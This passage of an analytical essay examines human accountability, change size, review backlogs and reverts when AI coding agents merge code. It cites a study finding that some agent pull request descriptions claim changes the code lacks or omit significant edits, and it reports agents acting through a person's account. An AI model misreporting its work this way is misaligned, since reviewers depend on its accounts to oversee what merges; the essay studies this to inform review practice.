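Chung and Hassan distinguish endorsement (someone's acceptance of a particular change) from accountability for the code after it merges. A team can be accountable for code that no individual endorsed. Even when the log shows a human review, the entry is the same for a 30-second glance as for a careful reading.

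### Separating the agent from the person

Manji proposes giving every agent role its own identity and reserving approval credentials for people. On GitHub, the permission to open a pull request also allows an account to submit reviews, so the repository also needs a rule that counts only approvals from a list of named people. Agents could still comment and merge, but only people could change the protection settings.

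He also recommends recording who made each decision and which session carried it out. If an agent can write that record, the record is only the agent's claim about what a person decided. The person therefore has to enter the decision through a channel no agent can use, such as an account whose credentials agents never receive.

Bashi AI has no track record with any of this yet. Agents were still acting through Manji's account three days after the study ended. He reports that another project gave its agent a separate identity in October 2026 after finding the same problem.

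Commit-then-review would need a slightly different record because nobody has to approve a change before it merges. The agent would merge under its own name, with a field naming the person responsible. Whoever later read the change would mark it as read from their own account. This would also solve the bookkeeping problem that led Stackable to reject commit-then-review, since the team could list every merge that nobody had marked as read.

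### A human sponsor

The person in that field is a sponsor, someone who answers for an agent's change as if they had written it. Two large open-source projects already require something similar. LLVM, a compiler project, lets contributors use any tool, but they must read everything a model generates before asking others to review it. The contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable", and should be able to answer questions during review. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to an increase in low-value AI-assisted contributions during 2025.

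The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy forbids agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A human submitter must review all AI-generated code, check the licences, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers who considered human accountability non-negotiable. The developer who offered to write the policy did not commit to enforcing it.

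The kernel project cares much less about identifying the agent. Contributors originally had to give the tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In *coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names gave vendors free advertising and added little useful information. Another proposal, *Documentation*, would drop the line but keep the submitter's duties. Dropping it makes sense if the only aim is to have someone to hold responsible, but it also discards the model version, which is needed to build up a track record for a particular agent.

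Some reviewers want to know who will be responsible for an AI-authored pull request before they review it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) appears to report on the same survey that found lower initial trust in these pull requests. Before reviewing one, 41.8 percent of respondents required evidence that a known human would maintain the code, and 32.2 percent looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent wrote, "I now ask who will own the change after merge." Passing tests mattered to 66.5 percent. Only 19.2 percent said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was.

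The survey also supports the argument that a sponsor can make up for what the agent lacks. Among the 195 respondents who described in substance how their communication had changed, about a quarter reported little or no difference, or even efficient reviews, when a trusted person owned the output and supplied context and tests. On this view, it hardly matters who typed the code. The agent answers routine questions and fixes most of its own mistakes, while the sponsor makes sure that it does both, updates the instructions and bears the consequences if something goes wrong. The sponsor is more than a scapegoat as long as he or she chooses the agent's tasks, limits its permissions and can stop it.

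A person named as the author of a change may not know or care about it as much as someone who wrote it would. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who programmed with ChatGPT with 26 who could use Google but not AI. The ChatGPT group considered 44.6 percent of the submitted code their own, compared with 80.8 percent in the other group. Only two of the 29 claimed sole authorship. The ChatGPT group performed better but retained less, which suggests that they would also have been worse at answering questions later. Students finishing an exercise differ from engineers who may be called at night to fix their code, and a professional may repair code without feeling that it is theirs. Still, defining a contributor as the author, as LLVM's policy does, doesn't give them the knowledge that people gain by writing the code.

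A sponsor should not count as the independent reviewer. Apache Ambari's *How to Commit* requires a committer other than the author to review normal changes, and describes a passing test as evidence that cannot replace technical review. If the sponsor stands in for the author, someone else has to do that review. Similarly, when GitHub's own coding agent does the work, approval from the person who requested it does not count towards the required reviews.

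### How many merges one sponsor can answer for

A person can put their name on any number of merges, but answering for them takes time. Let $t$ be the minutes a sponsor needs to understand a change before it merges. Let $q$ be the share of merges that draw a question later and $a$ the minutes needed to answer it, and let $f$ be the share that need a fix and $m$ the minutes needed to see the fix through. One merge then costs the sponsor, on average,

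$$t + qa + fm \text{ minutes}.$$

Take ten minutes to understand a change and ten to answer a question. About 7 percent of commits on Apache, Subversion and FreeBSD drew a reply, and 4.5 percent of agent merges needed a verified fix within 30 days. If a fix takes an hour of the sponsor's time, each merge costs

$$10 + (0.07 \times 10) + (0.045 \times 60) = 13.4 \text{ minutes}.$$

A sponsor with an hour a day can answer for four or five merges. The hypothetical team's ten engineers could together sponsor about 45 a day, slightly more than the 40 they merge, but that would take nearly all the time they had set aside for reading one another's changes. If a second engineer also reads each merge for ten minutes, each one takes 23.4 minutes of engineers' time and the team can handle only about 25 a day.

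The same 600 minutes were enough when the engineers wrote the 40 changes themselves, because they understood the changes from writing them. When an agent writes a change, the sponsor has to read it to understand it. Reading before the merge brings back some of the delay that commit-then-review was meant to avoid, although one person's reading is easier to schedule than three people's votes.

Bashi AI merged far more than this per person. Manji's sessions opened 185 of the 263 merges into the main branch from October 3 to October 16, which included ten working days. At 13.4 minutes each, sponsoring them properly would have taken him just over four hours every working day. Reading the 71 changes by colleagues that his account approved would have taken another 71 minutes a day. He also had to set priorities and write instructions for the agents. These figures don't show what he actually read,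 but the workload helps explain why he delegated some of the decisions.

Volume also changes what colleagues can infer from a fault about the person responsible. If 4.5 percent of those 185 merges needed a fix, Manji would have had about eight faults in two weeks. A volunteer who merges three changes a week, at the fault rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured for people, needs a fix about once in 14 weeks. Colleagues can reasonably ask the volunteer what went wrong. With eight faults every two weeks, they would have to compare the sponsor's fault rate with other people's to tell carelessness from volume. Penalizing every fault would mostly discourage people from sponsoring.

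A team can fit more merges into an hour by asking less of its sponsors. If they spend three minutes checking the purpose and scope of a change instead of ten understanding the code, each merge takes 6.4 minutes and an hour covers about nine. According to Manji, Anthropic reports that its engineers review the intent of a change rather than every line. Some of the time saved may be lost later to slower answers and repairs, since the sponsor has to learn the code when something breaks. The team should also record this narrower promise, so later readers know that the sponsor chose the task, checked the result against it and will see to any repair, but may never have read the code.

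## Whether agents keep their changes small

A sponsor can read 20 changed lines closely in ten minutes but can only skim 300. Apache's developers could usually judge a commit from the emailed diff alone, because a typical change was a few dozen lines at most. Small changes were also easy to revert. Reverting a commit that only fixes a memory leak just brings back the leak, but if the commit also renamed a function, reverting it breaks any code colleagues have since written using the new name.

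The number of changed lines is a rough guide to how hard a change is to review. Phorge, a project that makes code-review software, also recommends one idea per commit in *Writing Reviewable Code*. In its example, a 300-line change that converts tabs to spaces and a 30-line change that adds a feature are far easier to review separately than as one 330-line change. An agent can therefore make review harder by changing too many lines or by mixing purposes in one commit.

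### Studies that point in opposite directions

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 merged human ones, using a GitHub dataset retrieved in November 2025. The human pull requests tended to be larger. In a random pair of one human and one agent pull request, the human one changes more lines about two times in three (a Cliff's delta of 0.32, the chance that it is larger minus the chance that it is smaller). The difference in the number of files changed was greater, with a Cliff's delta of 0.45.

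*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* found an effect of almost the same strength in the opposite direction, with agents changing more lines than people. Among infrastructure pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026, the median pull request changed 302 lines for undisclosed agents, 247 for disclosed agents and 71 for people. A randomly chosen pull request from an undisclosed agent was larger than one from a person about two times in three.

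LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) also associates AI with larger changes. It covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams, and its monthly charts run from January to September 2025. The median pull request was 89 lines when an agent opened it, 96 when a developer had substantial help from AI, and 26 when a developer worked without AI. The report's headline ratio of 2.6 compares the 75th percentiles, which were 408 lines for assisted work and 157 for unassisted work. ETN, a Finnish technology outlet, gives the same ratio for a later LinearB dataset of 2.7 million pull requests. LinearB sells software for managing code review, so it benefits if customers believe review is under strain.

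Developers seem to share that impression. Of 377 engineers and managers surveyed, 67 percent said pull requests had grown, according to Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from which pull requests each study counted. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged ones. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), an earlier study by Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merge larger agent changes less often, so a sample of merged changes leaves out many of the biggest ones that agents proposed. In LinearB's data, teams merged only 32.7 percent of agent pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4 percent of manual ones. Under commit-then-review, nobody screens changes before the merge, so the size of proposed changes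 is more relevant than the size of those that projects merged after review.

The studies also counted lines differently. Ogenrwot and Businge added up the changes in every commit, so a line that an author wrote in one commit and rewrote in the next counted twice. Human pull requests usually had more commits, which would make them look larger than the final diff a reader sees. But the study's totals work out to an average of 18 commits per agent pull request and fewer than five per human one, so a minority of agent pull requests must have had a great many commits. Cliff's delta doesn't reflect this because it depends only on which of two pull requests is larger, not by how much.

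The studies also defined an agent's pull request differently. Ogenrwot and Businge's dataset mostly captures pull requests with disclosed agent involvement, so their human group may include undisclosed agent work. The infrastructure study classed a pull request as undisclosed agent work if even one commit carried an agent's signature, although a person might have written the rest.

Its agent pull requests are also newer. There were fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026, a fifth of the total. Infrastructure work may also involve larger changes, especially when someone sets up a new environment. Disclosed agents set up new environments in 34.0 percent of their pull requests, and people did so in 21.4 percent. But the researchers did not establish such a difference for undisclosed agents, whose pull requests were the largest, so the kind of task probably isn't the whole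 explanation.

Ogenrwot and Businge found that Copilot, Cursor and Devin made consistently small changes, while Codex and Claude Code varied more. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects, and concluded that most of the differences had limited practical importance.

We can't get a single ratio from these studies, and a team deciding about its own agent would learn more from a week of its own pull requests than from any of these medians. The studies do agree that agents mostly add code, while people alter more existing code. Ogenrwot and Businge found that human pull requests deleted more lines than agents' did. In LinearB's data, the 75th-percentile share of a pull request that altered code more than 21 days old was 37 percent for unassisted work and 17 percent for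 agents.

### Setting the size

*Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) found that vLLM and SGLang, two open-source projects for running language models, kept their changes small while their output grew about twentyfold. vLLM went from an average of 38 merges a month in 2023 to 797 a month between January 2025 and June 2026. In that last period, the median change was about the same size as at the beginning, adding 19 lines in vLLM and 22 in SGLang and touching two files in both.

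Li and colleagues say the two teams used AI tools intensively, but they could not measure how much of the code AI wrote. They attribute the growth to people because bot accounts opened under 0.2 percent of the merged pull requests, but that count excludes agents working through people's accounts. Many more people were also contributing. Still, the projects show that heavy use of AI and a rapid rise in merges need not bring larger changes.

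The simplest control is a line limit, which a merge gate can enforce without assessing the code. *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (Pearson, 2026) reports that LinearB recommends keeping pull requests below 300 lines, as much as a reader can manage at once. That limit would have stopped about half of the undisclosed agents' infrastructure pull requests, but slightly less than a quarter of the agent pull requests in LinearB's data. It is also far above the 12 to 35 lines typical of commit-then-review. A team that wants its members to judge changes from a notice would need a limit closer to 50 lines, with exceptions for generated files and mechanical edits such as converting tabs.

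A rule of one purpose per change is harder to enforce because software can't simply count purposes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that nearly 40 percent of agent pull requests combined several tasks, and that "too large" was among the top three reasons for rejecting them. It traces the problem partly to broad instructions, and advises developers to assign one small, self-contained task at a time or ask for a series of smaller pull requests. People mix purposes too. *Atomizer* (Mao, 2026) cites estimates that 11 to 40 percent of commits in real repositories have more than one purpose. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a commit is often only part of a pull request.

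LinearB's figures suggest that AI-assisted pull requests are often already divided into smaller commits. AI-assisted commits averaged 273 lines in 4.2 files, while unassisted ones averaged 498 lines in 7.5 files, yet the assisted pull requests were larger. In some cases a team could probably make its merges smaller just by merging these commits separately.

### What splitting can and cannot do

Splitting a change helps most when its parts have little to do with one another. Suppose a change has ten parts, and a careful reader checks each part against every other one. If the parts really belong to two unrelated fixes, five to each, merging the fixes separately cuts the number of pairs to check from 45 to 20:

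$$\frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45, \qquad 2 \times \frac{5 \times 4}{2} = 20.$$

If all ten parts implement one feature, merging them separately still leaves the reader all 45 pairs of parts to check against each other. The reader also has to find the other nine changes, some of which may not exist yet, and go through ten notices instead of one. Phorge likewise says that cutting a 1,000-line change into ten at random would produce pieces that make no sense and increase the overall complexity.

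An agent that has to meet a line limit therefore needs to know where to split its changes. Lin, Zhou and Li (2026), in *AtomicCommitBench*, tested this on 800 runs of two to eight consecutive commits from ten Python projects. They squashed each run into a single diff and had agents divide it into commits again. The resulting patches almost always applied cleanly in order, but the grouping was much less accurate. On a scale where 1 is the developer's grouping and 0 is no better than chance, GPT-5.4 running in Codex scored 0.46 and the weakest of the four setups scored 0.29. A common mistake was to group edits together because they were in the same file. In 35 percent of the runs, at least one file contained edits that the developer had put in different commits.

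A low score can also reflect a different but sensible grouping, since developers disagree about where one change ends. Newer models may do better. The agents had to separate finished work without seeing its history, which is harder than keeping tasks separate from the start. This is a reason to split the task before the agent begins, as a sponsor can, instead of having the agent split the diff at the end.

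Developers usually split a feature that is too big for one change into a chain of small pull requests, each built on the one before. The main advantage is that a colleague can object to the first pull request before anyone builds on it. But an agent can merge a whole chain within a minute, as one did at Bashi AI, so the feature is already finished when a colleague starts reviewing it. Making the agent wait for review after each pull request would preserve the advantage but add some delay.

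### Descriptions that don't match the code

The larger a change is, the more its reader depends on the description. A reader can compare 20 lines with the description in a minute or two. With 300 lines, they are more likely to use the description to decide where to look.

On average, agents describe their changes about as well as people do. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' descriptions matched their diffs slightly more closely than people's did. Pham and Ghaleb's *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents wrote better messages for individual commits (a similarity of 0.72, against 0.68 for people) but slightly worse summaries of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). However, a description can closely resemble the diff and still omit the most important edit.

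*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) searched 23,247 closed agent pull requests for descriptions that didn't match the code changes. A program compared the length of each description with the size of the change, checked whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and checked whether its wording fitted the type of task. The program flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 percent. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for Copilot.

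The researchers tested the program on 600 pull requests that two of them had judged by hand. About 74 percent of its flags were correct, but it caught only 55 percent of the clear mismatches. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the true number would be about

$$\frac{406 \times 0.742}{0.548} \approx 550,$$

or 2.4 percent. This is a rough correction because the 600 were not a simple random sample. Gong and colleagues also did not examine human pull requests, so we don't know whether people mislead their readers less often.

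They then classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. In 45.4 percent, the description claimed a change that the code did not contain, and in 22.0 percent it left out significant changes. The omissions are probably worse for someone reading after the merge, because a reader who trusts the description has no reason to look for an edit it doesn't mention. If the description claims a bug fix that was never made, someone will notice when the bug recurs.

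Review before merge kept most of the flagged pull requests out. Projects merged 28.3 percent of them, compared with 80.0 percent of the rest, so they made up 0.6 percent of all merges. The hypothetical team with 40 merges a day would merge one flagged change about every four days. If it merged every proposed change, 1.7 percent of its merges would be flagged, or about two every three days. Simple checks for empty diffs and leftover markers of unfinished work, which Gong and colleagues recommend, could stop some of these.

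A team can also rely less on the agent's account by having software add the diff, the list of changed files and the line count to the notice. The agent would then mainly have to supply the reason for the change. According to Phorge, the reason is the most important part of a commit message because a reader cannot get it from the code. A sponsor who assigned the task can check that reason quickly.

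Agents can still meet the condition that changes stay small, at least when size is measured in lines. Many of their changes are already small, and a repository can be set to reject larger ones automatically, so if a team receives 300-line merges, the main reason is that it hasn't set a limit. Keeping each change to one purpose is harder to guarantee, because it still depends on someone dividing the work sensibly, and the agents that Lin and colleagues tested were unreliable at dividing work that was already done. None of these studies imposed a limit on agents and measured whether reviewers then caught more faults.

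## When merges outrun the people who read them

A line limit controls how long each merge takes to read, but a team that makes its agents split their work will probably get more merges. The hypothetical team of ten engineers could read 60 changes a day and merged 40. Suppose the engineers now leave most of the coding to agents and the team merges 400 changes a day. If they can still read 60, or 15 percent, the main branch gains 340 unread changes each working day and 1,700 in a five-day week.

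Finding more time to read, or reading faster, closes only part of the gap.

| Reading time per engineer per day | Minutes per change | Changes read | Unread changes added per day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 10 | 60 (15%) | 340 |
| 2 hours | 10 | 120 (30%) | 280 |
| 1 hour | 5 | 120 (30%) | 280 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 240 (60%) | 160 |
| 6 hours 40 minutes | 10 | 400 (100%) | 0 |

To read everything within the original hour, the engineers would have to spend 90 seconds on each change.

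The backlog never shrinks if the team merges 400 changes every day, but a single busy day does much less harm. If the team merged 400 changes on Monday and then went back to 40 a day, it could read 20 extra changes a day and clear the backlog in 17 working days.

### Why only one of the rules has a brake

Under review before merge, the same 340 changes a day stay outside the main branch as open pull requests. After a week there are 1,700, and at 60 readings a day a new one will wait about 28 working days for review. The engineers can hardly miss the backlog, because they can see the list of open requests and the features they asked for haven't arrived. The obvious response is to give the agents less to do. The queue therefore limits the agents' output, but it does so crudely. It delays good changes along with bad ones, and a pull request that has waited nearly six weeks may well conflict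 with whatever merged in the meantime.

Authors feel this brake before the readers run out of capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, $\lambda$ changes arrive at random each day, the readers can finish $\mu$ a day, and the average time from arrival to approval is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} \text{ days}.$$

With $\mu = 60$, a change takes a twentieth of a day to get through review when 40 changes arrive per day and a tenth when 50 arrive, so 25% more arrivals double the delay. At 59 arrivals the delay is a full day, and at 60 or more the queue grows without limit. Real reviewers keep office hours and choose what to read first, so the model is better at predicting how the delay grows with arrivals than how long it will be.

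Commit-then-review has no such brake. The new feature works, or seems to, and the engineer gives the agent its next task. Other agents then build on the main branch, including its unread changes. A reader who reaches a change one day late now finds 400 later merges on top of it instead of 40.

Human teams seldom had to slow their commits for reviewers to keep up, because writing code took longer than reading it. Osmani (2026) calls this a "happy accident" in *Agentic Code Review*. At Apache, the committers were volunteers who both wrote and read the changes, so a rush of commits could last only as long as they had free time.

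Review before merge can also fail under load if the people in charge of the queue get tired of it. They can approve changes after a glance or exempt some from approval. At 90 seconds per change, the ten engineers could approve all 400 every day.

### How the queue grew, and how teams got round it

Pull requests took longer to review and merge as engineers produced more code with AI, according to a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. Jellyfish, which supplied the data and announced a preliminary version of the paper, says the study covers 100,000 software engineers at 500 companies. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that engineers using AI produced 30 percent more code and 23 percent more pull requests, while the average time to review and merge a pull request rose 49 percent, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviews slowed even though the share of employees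 doing them rose by 14 percent.

The wait grew about twice as much as the number of pull requests, as one would expect if reviewers were already fairly busy. Harder changes would have the same effect, however, and the two accounts of the paper differ on this. Jellyfish reports that code quality doesn't seem to suffer, while TechRadar reports that AI-generated code needs substantially more corrections.

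*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies 802 developers at one business software company, using records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by 1.46.

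The company also had more developers by then, so total pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review as before. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

At first the review queue grew. Among pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer, the slowest tenth initially took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell, because the company had begun to let many of them skip human review and go through AI reviewers and automatic approval instead.

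The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers went from covering about 19 percent to 84 percent. Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers involved. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, so the reviewers as a group were doing more work. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold:

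$$\frac{0.21 \times 3.1}{0.39} \approx 1.7, \qquad \frac{0.32 \times 3.1}{0.11} \approx 9.$$

Managers at this company chose to stop holding merges back. Elsewhere, the same thing seems to have happened without anyone deciding it. Osmani relays figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Median review time rose by 441.5 percent, and merges with no review at all rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani cautions that Faros AI sells products to teams with this problem, but the first company's records also show a longer review queue and more merges that skip it.

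Reviewers also appear to have skimmed more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that people left fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. Overloaded reviewers evidently rush through other work as well as the agents'. Similarly, at the company with the doubling target, an author's AI-labelled pull requests were as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests that month.

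So a team that officially requires review before merge may already be using commit-then-review for a third of its changes, except that nobody has promised to read those changes later.

### More merges, more incidents

As human review declined at the company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that many defects and incidents don't lead to reverts. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault, so if people read less of the code, they may revert fewer faults even though more are there. A flat revert rate is therefore weaker evidence after a fall in review than before.

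Repair work can grow even when the revert rate is steady. Reverts per developer increased by a factor of 1.4 as pull requests per developer increased by a factor of 1.8.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* gives figures for incidents, which are closer to what users experience. Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, concludes that its incidents have grown roughly in proportion to changes. On its busiest weekdays it merged about 30 changes in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026 (the average over all calendar days is roughly half the peak). It averaged 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, then had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. The average of those two quarters is 2.3 times the 2024 level. In the first quarter alone, incidents seemed to be growing more slowly than merges, because output was already about 2.5 times the earlier level.

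Two quarters at one company are too little evidence for a general rule, and Honeycomb also hired engineers and moved people to new products during that time. The company reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards such as feature flags, which let it switch off a new feature without a new release. People also still review the code its autonomous agent writes. That agent's merges rose from 3 in April to 70 in four weeks of June, when they made up 8.4 percent of all merges.

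Faros AI found a much worse trend, with incidents per pull request up by 242.7 percent. The three sources disagree about whether the average change became more dangerous, perhaps because they measured different things at very different companies. Proportional growth alone would be a problem for the ten engineers. If 4.5 percent of merges need a verified fix, 40 merges a day lead to about two fixes and 400 lead to 18. If each fix takes an hour of somebody's attention, as in the sponsor's calculation, repairs would take 18 hours a day, and the whole team has only ten hours for reading. The engineers would have to take that time from review or from directing the agents, and if they took it from review, they would read even fewer than 60 changes.

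### Thousands of merges a day

The fastest growth on record is at Anthropic, which makes coding agents. On October 13, the company reported merging an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day "as of September" (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure is probably a peak. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), shows about 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, about 17,000 in early September and a maximum of 30,401 on September 9.

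At the hypothetical team's pace of ten minutes per change, reading even 17,000 changes a day would take about 350 people working eight hours each, and the peak day would have taken more than 600.

This volume also strains the automatic checks. Many projects use a merge queue, which tests each change against the latest main branch before merging it. According to @IT, a Japanese technology site that summarized Anthropic's post, a lock on the whole repository no longer works when thousands of changes merge in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates on automatic tests that run after the merge and before deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts. This follows the order of commit-then-review, with software doing much of the checking. The tests need capacity too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automatic test jobs grew 25-fold in six months,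 and that engineers patched the test-selection service three times before they found a lasting solution.

People still review some of this code. According to a passage from Anthropic's post quoted in Second Thoughts, the engineers mentioned earlier, who review intent rather than every line, are the seven who built the company's new version control system. They look at every change to that system, but we can't assume that all 17,000 merges get the same attention.

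According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a separate Anthropic post reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026 on the team that develops Claude Code, while the share that had to be reverted fell by over 40 percent. Low-risk changes there need no human approval if they pass automatic review and security checks. If merges exactly doubled and the revert share fell by exactly 40 percent, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth, a good result for twice the output. This is the strongest evidence here that a team can merge more code than people can read without a matching rise in reverts. However, it is a company's account of its own product, the team has several layers of automatic checks and unusually good access to the models, and the figures have the same weakness as every revert count.

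### The objection that review isn't the bottleneck

Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, argues that review is rarely the bottleneck. It suggests counting the changes that have passed review but haven't yet reached users. The higher this number, the less likely review is the bottleneck. By its figures, 92 percent of teams release changes in batches rather than independently, so for most teams the bottleneck must come after review, in manual testing, approval boards or awkward deployment. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* makes a broader version of the argument, adding product decisions, design reviews and compliance to the list.

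Reviewed changes waiting for release are weaker evidence of a release bottleneck than Octopus Deploy thinks. Suppose a team can review 60 changes a day and releases everything it has reviewed on Friday afternoon. On Thursday evening 240 reviewed changes are waiting, so by Octopus Deploy's test review is not the constraint. But the Friday release could carry any number of changes. Releasing daily would get each change to users sooner, but the team would still deliver 300 a week. Doubling its review capacity would let it deliver 600. Release is the bottleneck when reviewed changes are left over after each release and their number keeps growing.

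O'Reilly's own evidence also points to a delay before release. O'Reilly cites CircleCI data on 28 million workflows (automatic build and test runs), which show a great deal of activity on feature branches but flat or falling throughput on the main branch. If releases were the main problem, finished work would probably collect on the main branch. Instead, it seems to collect before the merge, where either review or failing tests could be holding it up. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* likewise names verification, code review and security as the new bottlenecks.

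The objection does hold against the idea that faster review alone would deliver more software. Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in completed software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found moderately more new apps on four large marketplaces but no increase in total usage. They attribute the lost gains to human bottlenecks throughout the production chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low enough that additional AI work can do little to replace scarce human work.

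But a slow release process doesn't give anyone more time to read. If the ten engineers release every two weeks, each release contains 4,000 merges, and they have read 600 of them. Waiting is useful because it lets them pick out the most worrying changes before users get them, but the remaining 3,400 merges go out unread.

If anything, the objection weakens the case for merging first. Apache adopted commit-then-review so that its volunteers wouldn't have to wait for a review before committing. But if a change won't be released until Friday, merging it on Tuesday instead of Wednesday doesn't get it to users any sooner. It helps only colleagues, or their agents, who need to build on the change that day.

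### Adding a brake

A team that wants to keep commit-then-review can limit the number of unread merges. It needs the record of read changes described earlier and a merge gate that stops agents once the unread total reaches the limit. At 400 merges a day, agents would reach a limit of 300 during the first day. After that, they could merge only as fast as the ten engineers read, which is 60 changes a day. If the engineers always read the oldest change first, no change would stay unread for more than about five working days.

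Authors could still merge without waiting for a particular reviewer whenever there was room under the limit, so some of Apache's original benefit would survive. But the team would lose the extra output. The remaining 340 changes a day would wait outside the main branch, just as they would under review before merge, until the engineers gave the agents fewer tasks or decided which changes nobody needed to read.

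## How cheaply a merged change can be undone

Commit-then-review lets some faulty changes into the main branch on the assumption that colleagues can easily revert them. At Apache, about twenty people could revert Stein's work. But running the revert is often the easiest part of undoing a change. Someone first has to notice the fault and find the change that caused it. The revert must not break what colleagues have built since, and afterwards someone may have to repair effects outside the code.

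Suppose an agent's change makes an online shop charge some customers twice. Customers may take weeks to spot this on their bank statements, and the engineers have to search everything merged in those weeks for the cause. Other agents may have rewritten the checkout page in the meantime, which could make the change harder to revert. Even after a successful revert, the shop still has to refund the customers.

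### Noticing the fault

Some faults stay in the code for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits that five AI coding tools had made in 6,299 GitHub repositories. To find new issues, they used static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the files before and after each commit. Of the 464,900 new issues they could track, 22.7 percent were still in the repository's latest version. Issues more than nine months old were about as likely to remain (22.8 percent) as those less than three months old (21.3 percent). The two groups come from different commits, but the pattern suggests that issues that survive the first few months tend to stay.

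Users would not notice most of these issues. "Code smells", such as unused variables, made up 89.3 percent of them, and a team may reasonably leave an unused variable alone. Correctness issues made up 6.0 percent and security issues 4.7 percent. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, about 86 percent were real, and the program had correctly identified whether they survived in about 85 percent of cases. The researchers scanned commits on every branch, so some issues that disappeared may never have reached the main branch. They tracked only AI-authored commits, so the figures don't show how long people's mistakes last by comparison.

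Two of their examples show that a serious fault can outlast a trivial one. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, Claude left an unused variable, and the maintainer removed it the next day in a commit about a linting error (a warning from an automatic style check). In Firecrawl, a tool that collects web pages, Devin used a variable it had never defined, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The fix came 42 days later.

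Thorough review and testing don't guarantee that developers will catch a bug early either. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes. One, shipped on March 26, was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company fixed the bug on April 10.

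The other two changes lowered quality for different users at different times, so the complaints looked like ordinary variation. One reduced the default amount of reasoning, and Anthropic reverted it after 34 days. The company knew which change users disliked and could have reverted it at any time, but first tried to make the setting easier to find. The other, an instruction to be brief, lasted four days. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that seven weeks passed before the company explained the decline. Both changes were easy to revert, so nearly all the delay came from noticing the harm and deciding what to do about it.

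### Finding the change responsible

A high volume of merges makes the search for a faulty one only slightly longer if engineers can reproduce the fault whenever they like. They test the version halfway between the last good one and the current one, see which half contains the fault, and repeat. Each test halves the number of possible merges, so 280 merges take at most nine tests and 2,800 take at most twelve.

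If they can't reproduce the fault, they may have to read all the suspect changes. At ten minutes each, 280 changes take about 47 hours and 2,800 take about 467. Anthropic's forgetfulness bug was closer to this case. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. The team needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

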